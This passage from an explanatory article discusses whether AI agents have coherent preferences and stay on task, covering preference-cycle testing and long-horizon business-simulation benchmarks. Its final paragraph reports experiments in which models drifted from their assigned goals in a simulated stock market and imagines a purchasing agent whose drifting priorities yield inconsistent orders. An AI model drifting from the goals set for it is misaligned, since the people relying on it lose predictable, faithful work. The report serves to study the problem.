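A tester can find a preference cycle from the agent's choices alone, but needs to know the right answer to separate bias from variance. This is why Hägele and colleagues used exam questions and programming tests. They could measure how much a model's free-form answers about safety varied, but not their bias, because no single answer was correct.

These results therefore don't show that longer reasoning or larger size makes a model's preferences more cyclic. They are another reason to repeat each question when testing preferences, since a model that reasons at length about two suppliers may give a different answer next time.

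### Staying on task over long work

Developers usually use "long-term coherence" to mean an agent's ability to keep working sensibly towards a goal for a long time. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each job is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and models that do well on short tasks often fail to sustain that performance. A later version, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers.

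In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for a year, over hundreds of turns, but can see only the last 20. It has to keep notes in a scratchpad, and if it doesn't write down which clients have cheated it, it will repeat expensive mistakes. Coherence here includes staying aligned with the goal, remembering important facts, and avoiding repetition and invention.

An agent with coherent preferences could still fail this test. For example, it might always prefer honest clients to dishonest ones but forget which are which. Conversely, the box-buying agent could keep orderly records and deliver boxes on time for a year, yet never be able to say which supplier is best.

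Final profits are also an imperfect measure of staying on task, because they depend partly on business skill. *MerchantBench* simulates 365 days of running an online shop. In 48 runs with eight language models, the best combination of model and software ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants. An agent might get such a result by losing track of its orders, or just by setting poor prices.

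*Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) usefully distinguishes two kinds of coherence. "Counting-down" coherence starts from an ideal agent and subtracts for every waste or contradiction, so an agent loses credit if it can be money-pumped. "Counting-up" coherence starts from a rock, which achieves nothing, and adds credit as an agent's skills and actions combine to produce larger effects. Building a house requires a lot of counting-up coherence because most of the steps are useless until the others are done. The essay suggests that an agent with enough counting-up coherence will also begin to look coherent in the counting-down sense, because observers will find fewer mistakes.

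This helps explain how people can say that AI agents are becoming both more and less coherent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Kwa and colleagues that the length of tasks that models complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models can therefore stay on task longer while the mistakes they still make become less consistent.

Losing track of a goal can still affect an agent's preferences. *Inherited Goal Drift* also cites experiments by Arike and colleagues (2025) in which several models drifted from their assigned goals in a simulated stock market. If a purchasing agent's priorities drifted this way, each order might fit the agent's ranking that month, but the year's orders together could contain a cycle, as with the agent whose weights shifted between comparisons.
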